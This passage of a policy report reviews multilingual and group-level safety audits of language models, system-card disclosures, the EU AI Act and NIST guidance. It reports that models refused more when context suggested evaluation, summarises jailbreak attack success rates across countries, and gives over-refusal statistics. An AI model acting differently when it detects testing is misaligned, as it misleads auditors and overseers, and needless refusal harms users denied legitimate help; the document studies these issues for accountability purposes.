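| Qwen3-32B | English | 80.9% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Kannada | 63.8% | 88.9% |

When the context indicated ordinary use, Gemma refused harmful prompts more often in all five Indian languages than in English, while Qwen3 refused them less often. All four models in the audit refused more in every language when the context indicated that they were being evaluated. For Qwen3, this reduced the gap in refusal rates between English and Kannada from 17.1 points to 2.6. Auditors whose prompts look like a test could therefore miss most of a gap that users would encounter.

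Gaps in over-refusal between languages can be small. *HealMed* (2026) counted outright refusals of medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 1.5% of the questions in Swahili, 2.0% in Zulu and none in English, German or Spanish. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

### Prompts written for particular countries

The audits so far mostly reuse the same requests in every language. *XL-SafetyBench* instead has separate prompts for ten countries, each in one local language. Its larger part contains 450 attack prompts per country, built around local institutions and crimes, such as fraud involving the lump-sum deposits that South Korean tenants pay. Language models drafted the material, and two native speakers per country selected from it. GPT-5.2 judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 82.9% of a sample of 700 responses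 from seven of the countries.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against five of the ten leading models in the audit.

| Model | United States | Türkiye | South Korea | UAE | All ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 7.1% | 21.1% | 5.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 31.3% | 38.9% | 26.2% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 30.9% | 61.8% | 78.4% | 43.4% |
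| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 33.8% | 45.3% | 63.8% | 47.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.0% | 96.2% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 92.0% |

Results varied far more between models than between countries. The ten models' averages ranged from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3, while country averages ranged from 34.5% for the United States to 57.0% for the UAE. Seven of the ten models did worst on the UAE prompts, but Llama 4 Maverick did better on them than on any other country's.

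The contrast between the two audits is most striking for Grok. In the MultiJail audit, its models were least safe in English, but in this one Grok 4.20 was ten times safer on the American prompts than on the Turkish ones. The audits used different versions of Grok and different prompts, so we can't tell which difference mattered, and neither result describes Grok in general.

Differences between countries in *XL-SafetyBench* are hard to interpret because the prompts also differ, and those for the UAE may just be stronger attacks. Every prompt had already succeeded against at least one of three other models, which inflates the success rates, possibly more for some models than others. With one language per country, the results can't separate the effect of Arabic from that of subjects specific to the UAE.

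A smaller part of the benchmark tests whether models identify local taboos. It contains 100 everyday requests per country, each containing a cultural mistake, such as a plan in Türkiye that involves throwing bread away. When the researchers asked about the taboo directly, the ten models identified it 83.2% of the time on average. When it was one detail of a longer request, they identified it 49.9% of the time, with 69.5% for the United States and under 40% for India and Türkiye. These mistakes are much less serious than helping with fraud, but the drop shows that a model can identify a taboo when asked about it and still miss it in a longer request. A quiz on local customs would therefore be a poor substitute for testing with realistic requests.

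### Ten African languages

The AfriGuard audit, which uses locally based prompts built by Azime and colleagues, covers the newest models of any of these audits. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the responses of ten models from 0 to 100 on how safely they handled harmful and harmless requests and on the quality of their language.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
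|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

All ten models scored lower for safety in the African languages than in English. The gap was 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 44 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Luna's score may be slightly too high because its judge comes from the same developer. Automated judges have also been less reliable in some African languages than in others. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the difference between 2 points and 44.

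Guard models were bad at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in the African languages. The team measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases caught and is about 50% for random guesses on a balanced set like this one. Nearly half of the models scored 53.1% or less. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the others tended to flag harmless ones, so a Hausa speaker could go unprotected in one product and have ordinary questions blocked in another.

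General-purpose models did better at this task, and so did small models with suitable training. An open model of 9 billion parameters, adapted to African languages, reached 90.6%. Azime and colleagues also trained a classifier of 270 million parameters on their own data, and it was competitive with much larger guard models. Existing guard models therefore seem to score poorly more because they lack suitable training data than because of any limit on what a small model can learn.

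### Unable to answer, and counted as safe

In the African languages, many models failed to help with harmful requests because their responses were garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. Azime and colleagues call this incidental non-assistance. A test that counts only harmful answers would classify these responses as safe, so a model would appear to become less safe as its Yoruba improved.

*XL-SafetyBench* also found that a low attack success rate can reflect incompetence rather than safety, in this case among models that companies and institutes had built for particular countries. It reports irrelevant and incoherent replies separately from real refusals. Of the seven local models against which fewer than 35% of attacks succeeded, four produced more irrelevant or incoherent replies than refusals. Attacks succeeded only 8% of the time against CroissantLLM, a French and English model, but it also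 scored close to chance on a test of general knowledge. The ten leading models hardly ever gave irrelevant or incoherent replies, so the problem mainly affects comparisons that include weak models.

Safety benchmarks can also miscount refusals as successes when the prompts are harmless. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful the 315 English prompts in MultiJail look, and it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless. One of the 45 asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details, and the benchmark counts a refusal to answer it as safe.

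### Which gaps recur

Weaker safety in African languages is the best-supported of these gaps for small open models. That gap has narrowed in the newest commercial models. Medical refusals nearly disappeared between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which also suggests that gaps are shrinking in newer commercial models. Weaker protection against hateful requests about disabled people recurs across models and in two languages, but only within MiJaBench, so a second team would need to replicate the finding with different prompts. Claude 3 Opus and Gemma 3 refused some users more often depending on who they claimed to be, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase, and Qwen 3 refused nobody.

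Changing the judge has affected some results more than others. For the swapped requests in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, a second judge reproduced 42 of 44 differences in refusals between pairs of identities, including every difference above 20%. Deciding whether an answer is harmful is harder than telling whether a model has refused to write a joke. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the unsafe-response rate of GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. Their judges also disagreed more in Javanese (16% of responses) than in any other language (7% to 12%), so the choice of judge could account for a gap of a few points between Javanese and English.

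Mistranslation has little effect on average results but accounts for some of the extreme ones. Native speakers rated 945 translated MultiJail prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found noticeable or serious flaws in 11%. Six of the 50 largest prompt-specific gaps involved severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. One Bengali translation turned a question about selling drugs to children into one about selling them medicine. An auditor who finds an alarming result for a single prompt should have a native speaker check the translation before attributing the result to the model.

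Models' weaknesses have generally shrunk more with single messages than in longer conversations, so single-turn audits may understate the gaps that remain. The newest models the audits cover are GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and none covers the newer GPT-6 Astra. Since the gaps have differed so much between versions of the same model family, an auditor would have to measure them again in each new model.

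## What developers report and what rules require

Outsiders rely mostly on a model's system card or model card to learn whether the model performs worse for some groups. In this document, the developer describes how it tested the model before release, and it largely decides what to include. European law requires representative test data only for certain uses of AI, and the main guidance from government testing bodies is voluntary.

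### What the cards break down

The table compares the main tests of how three models respond to harmful requests. The first column draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the second on OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, and the third on Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | Seven, all named | Not named | "Multiple", not named |
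| Group with its own tests | Children, as targets of abuse | Users under 18 | None named |
| Form of the results | One rate for all languages, with some harms shown separately | One score per kind of harm | Change since the previous model |
| Number of prompts | Not given for single messages | Not given | Not given |
| Judge | Not identified, but staff experts read transcripts | Not identified | Automated |

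Two of these models already have successors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version of Fable on 9 November, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a newer Gemini model. That report's chapters deal with weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are risks to society more than to particular groups of users.

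Anthropic's card is the most specific about languages. Its prompts cover 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation), Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, and its over-refusal rate was 0%. With the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, the rates were 99.53% and 0.34%. All four figures pool the seven languages.

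A pooled figure does at least limit how badly a model can do in any one language. If a language makes up a share $v_g$ of the test and the overall unsafe-response rate is $T$, the rate in that language is highest when every failure falls there:

$$r_g \le \frac{T}{v_g}$$

If each of the seven languages has an equal share, no language can have an unsafe-response rate above 3.3% on claude.ai, where $T$ is 0.47%. Without the system prompt, $T$ is 5.33% and the limit is 37%, which is too high to be reassuring. The limit rises quickly as groups get smaller. Seven languages and 16 policy areas make 112 combinations, and if these have equal shares, the unsafe-response rate on claude.ai could be as high as 53% in one of them, such as self-harm in Hindi.

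An overall score from earlier in 2026 hid a weakness in one subject area. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests overall but failed on more than a quarter of those about illegal drugs. *Section 8* also reports minimal differences between the seven languages. Anthropic has therefore compared languages before, and it could publish the seven separate rates for each new model with almost no extra work.

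Drugs also account for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, which preceded it by a few weeks. In one test, Fable 5.1 refused to give an injection dose and then explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades this test strictly, so it counted such replies as failures, although many of them discouraged drug use. People who inject drugs, or nurses who treat them, might label the same reply safe, so labels from the affected group would be useful here.

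Readers can't work out how precise a breakdown would be without a count of prompts, and the published margins of error don't provide one. If the margins are 95% intervals for independent responses, Fable 5.1's single-message result is based on about 3,600 responses without the system prompt and about 28,000 with it. Both tests cover the same languages and policy areas, so the difference may come from repeated runs of the same prompts.

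Tests of longer conversations are much smaller. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 60% of conversations about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, plus or minus 14 points. About 47 independent conversations would give that margin, or six or seven per language if they were split among seven languages. Anthropic does give a count for its new test of influence operations, which has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, those 160 conversations provide about as much information as 29 independent ones.

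### Teenagers in the cards

Of the three developers, only OpenAI reports safety results for a specific user group. Its tests for under-18s measure how well Astra follows rules written for teenagers. Those rules are stricter than the ones for adults, so the scores can't show whether a teenager gets a worse answer than an adult to the same harmless question. OpenAI also ran the tests with its protections for teenagers on, so the scores don't show how often the system misclassifies a 15-year-old as an adult and applies the adult rules.

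Anthropic limits claude.ai to adults, and its child-safety tests mainly concern people who want to harm children. That makes sense for the product as designed, but some teenagers will use claude.ai anyway, and other companies can build services for minors on Anthropic's models if they add further safeguards.

### Results that can't reveal a gap

Google's multilingual result is the hardest to use because Google DeepMind reports it only as a change of +0.11% from Gemini 3.0 Pro. The change would be the same whether safe responses rose from 99% to 99.11% or from 80% to 80.11%. A small average change can also combine a large gain in one language with a large loss in another. Developers can use such figures to check that a new model is no worse overall than the last one, but the figures don't show how the model performs in a particular language, such as Thai.

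xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes an internal set of harmful requests in several languages, including English, Spanish and Chinese, with a separate model as judge. One combined rate from this set would miss the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found in Grok models, which were less safe in English than in Bengali.

Guard models need their own tests in each language, because a guard can block harmless Swahili even when the chatbot it protects is safe in Swahili. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the guard model gpt-oss-safeguard uses an academic exam translated into 14 languages as its multilingual check. A model that does well on the exam in Swahili probably understands the language, but the exam doesn't test whether it can tell a threat from a joke.

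Coverage has improved in at least one respect. For the interim release of Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes single-message tests in English only.

### A public safety index

Independent scores could fill some of these gaps, since the same tester runs the same prompts on every model. On 1 December 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index, described in its *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, whose requests use common tricks for getting past a model's refusals. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on refusals.

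A combined score like this can hide opposite problems in two groups. Suppose refusals of harmful requests count for two-thirds of the score and answers to harmless ones count for the rest. A model that refuses 96% of harmful requests and answers 87% of harmless ones in one language, but refuses 90% and answers 99% in another, would score 93 in both. Speakers of the first language would face 13 times the rate of wrongful refusals, while speakers of the second would get unsafe responses at two and a half times the rate. Splitting the index by language would therefore help only if the two rates were also reported separately.

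Artificial Analysis has deliberately started with harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as child abuse, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves bias and marginalisation for a later version because it considers the right response a matter of judgement. This is a reasonable way to avoid disputes between labellers, but it doesn't justify postponing comparisons between users. Testing whether a model protects Hausa speakers from self-harm instructions as well as it protects English speakers requires no more judgement than the present score does.

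The index also measures slightly different things for different models. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' services, which may include guard models, but runs open models without guard models. The results reflect what a determined attacker could do with each kind of model, but they are less useful to customers of a company that puts a guard model in front of an open model.

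### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act is the nearest thing to a legal standard for representative test sets. It covers the data providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose. They must also have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The provider must account for the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate.

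The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently" representative data, but it does settle the target population by tying the data to an intended purpose. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications for hospitals in Malta. Translated British applications would be in the right language but would fit the setting badly, because they would describe British qualifications and careers. A sample of 100 real Maltese applications for nursing jobs would fit much better, but if only eight came from men, that would be too few to measure how often the software wrongly rejects men. The Act's reference to groups suggests that it requires enough cases from each group as well as the right proportions, though that is an interpretation. Providers can combine several datasets to meet the requirements, so one can match the applicants while another adds men.

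Other parts of the Act come closer to requiring results broken down by group. Under Article 13, the instructions a provider gives to organisations using a high-risk system must describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups. The technical documentation for regulators must give the system's accuracy for those groups as well as its overall accuracy. Neither duty requires the provider to publish the figures.

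All of this applies only to high-risk systems, which are systems for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and some police work, and safety components of products that already need outside approval. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because hundreds of millions of people ask it about their health or debts.

Developers of general-purpose models have different duties. They must document how they tested the model and, where applicable, what data they used, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect the whole EU market. The rules for these duties don't use the phrase "sufficiently representative". The closest equivalent is in the EU's code of practice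 for general-purpose models. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, points out that the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to have external validity, which means that test results carry over to real-world conditions.

Requiring external validity could achieve much of what a requirement for representative test data would. An English-only test would be weak evidence about a model released in all 24 official EU languages. But the requirement concerns systemic risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and a tendency to refuse harmless medical questions in Maltese would be hard to classify as one. A developer can therefore comply without measuring most of the gaps that audits of language models have found.

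### The 2026 changes to the Act

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk rules before most of them took effect. It moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Until those dates, Article 10 shows what regulators will expect but doesn't bind anyone.

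The regulation also added Article 4a, on the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias. EU data-protection law restricts the processing of data such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, so a provider that wants to compare error rates between ethnic groups may have no lawful way to find out which group each person belongs to. The original Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a keeps that exception and extends it to organisations that use such systems, and to other AI systems and models.

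This matters for chatbots, which mostly fall outside the high-risk rules. A developer could now ask volunteers for their ethnicity and compare how often a model wrongly refuses them. The exception is narrow. The developer must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The conditions carried over from the original Act also bar it from letting other parties access the data, which makes an independent check difficult. An outside auditor might have to write the analysis and let the developer run it.

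Article 4a permits developers to use restricted data to look for bias but doesn't require them to look. It also doesn't help with groups they can already study, such as those defined by age, sex or language. Data on these traits isn't restricted, so the old law was not the reason model cards lack results by language.

### NIST's draft and the civil-rights reply

The United States has no counterpart to Article 10 for language models, and in 2026 its lending rules moved away from testing for unequal effects. Its main contribution is technical guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft released on 30 January 2026 that covers tests software can run and score. The draft gives voluntary advice on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting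 the results. NIST calls the practices preliminary and acknowledges that such tests can't meet every objective.

Comments on NIST's initial draft closed on 31 March. The international network's July guide still links to that draft, which suggests that NIST hadn't issued a final version by then.

In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups asked for substantial changes to the draft. They argue that the most important decisions are made when testers choose what to measure, and that a well-run test can still miss discrimination if it wasn't designed to look for it. They want evaluators of AI used in areas such as housing, lending, health care and criminal justice to test for both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and to report performance separately for each legally protected class.

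The letter defines disparate treatment as different outputs for identical inputs, which is what a paired test measures. Disparate impact also includes gaps that arise because groups ask different things. The signatories are right to ask for both, but measuring disparate impact requires real requests from people whose group the tester knows, and they don't explain how an evaluator should obtain those requests or how many would be needed for each group.

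The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) draws its practical advice from its own tests of how several language models recommend homes to buyers. The tests looked for racial steering, where buyers of different races are shown different neighbourhoods. Staff who read the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA also warns that a company may withdraw the model used as the judge, which would interrupt the series of results. A new judge with different weaknesses could also create or hide a gap between groups.

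Voluntary guidance can't meet some of the letter's requests to NIST, such as "mandatory assessment" of discriminatory outputs. NIST could still recommend disaggregated results, and that would have some influence because other bodies build on its documents.

### International guidance and joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is one of those bodies. Its members are nine countries, including Kenya and Japan, and the European Union. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it shifted its focus to the science of testing. Its July guide for outside testers who use existing benchmarks recommends defining what they want to measure, inspecting test items by hand where possible, favouring diverse items, and checking whether there are enough of them to detect a difference. It also recommends that prompts and conversations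 resemble real use as far as is practical.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells testers to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, which is its most useful advice for comparing groups. It doesn't ask for a separate sample from each language, and a pooled sample can hide a judge's failures in the language with the fewest responses. If 95% of the checked responses are in English and the judge is right about 97% of those, its overall accuracy will be about 92% even if it gets every non-English response wrong.

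The guide mostly covers capabilities, meaning what a model can do at its best. It leaves out tests of refusal and of how a model tends to behave, which supply most of the evidence on harmful responses and over-refusal. Its principles would apply easily to these tests, but a developer can't cite the guide as a standard for the safety tests in its system card.

The network's members have gone further than their written advice. In their joint tests of chatbots and agents, they compared the automated judge with human labellers in each language separately. These tests are good models for the disclosure that developers' cards lack.

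### The American auditors

Six US companies have promised to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. That promise alone doesn't determine what the auditors will examine, so it is still unclear whether anyone will check which languages and groups the test sets cover.

The companies could specify in the auditors' contracts which results the auditors will see. Auditors who see the number of prompts and failures in each language can calculate the margins of error and look for weak spots, even if the prompts stay secret. If they receive only the overall rates, they can do little more than check the arithmetic.

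### Should separate results be mandatory?

The case for legally requiring developers to report safety results by language rests on how little they have volunteered. Anthropic runs its tests in seven languages but publishes only a pooled score. A company has few commercial reasons to disclose that its model is less safe in Hindi, and users can't demand a figure they don't know exists. Reporting by language would also let outsiders reweight the results to match their own population. A school system in which 40% of pupils write in Arabic could calculate its expected failure rate, which it can't do from a pooled score.

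The largest developers can afford to test their models on representative datasets. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 prompts per group, or 69,000 for 30 languages. At $0.20 per label, the rate paid for one African-language benchmark, three human labels for each response would cost about $41,000. Paying native speakers $12 an hour to write the prompts, at five minutes each, would add $69,000. Harmless prompts for measuring over-refusal would roughly double the total, and pay would be higher in many countries. These sums are trivial for a company with hundreds of millions of users but not for a university group releasing a small open model, so any duty to run such tests should depend on how widely people use a model.

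Privacy is a much stronger objection to reporting results for some groups than for others. Developers can report results by language without personal data, because the test prompt itself shows which language it is in. To measure real gaps by race, religion or disability, a developer would have to collect sensitive facts about users or guess them, and guessing introduces the errors that distort credit audits. Paired tests avoid this problem but measure only part of the gap. A paid panel of volunteers is probably the best source for the rest, and it would be a mistake to require developers to infer the ethnicity of every user.

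Gaming is harder to prevent. A developer could choose easy prompts for the languages where its model is weak, or merge those languages into a category such as "African languages". To prevent this, someone other than the developer has to define the groups, choose at least some of the prompts, and keep those prompts private so that nobody can train on them.

Published breakdowns could also show attackers which language has the weakest protection, but outside researchers already publish such comparisons, and attackers can try several languages in an afternoon. Delaying publication briefly so that the developer can fix a severe weakness first would remove most of the risk. Misreading is a more likely problem, since a journalist may well write about a group whose results look bad only by chance. Developers should therefore publish the counts along with the percentages.

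These considerations support requiring developers to report results by language first, because doing so poses almost no privacy risk and audits have found large gaps between languages in some models. For each language it advertises, a developer would state the number of harmful and harmless prompts, the number of failures on each type, whether native speakers wrote the prompts, and how often the judge agreed with people. The requirement could then extend to age for companies that already sort their users by age. For race, religion and disability, the evidence favors periodic studies with volunteers, reviewed by an auditor, over reporting results in every system card.
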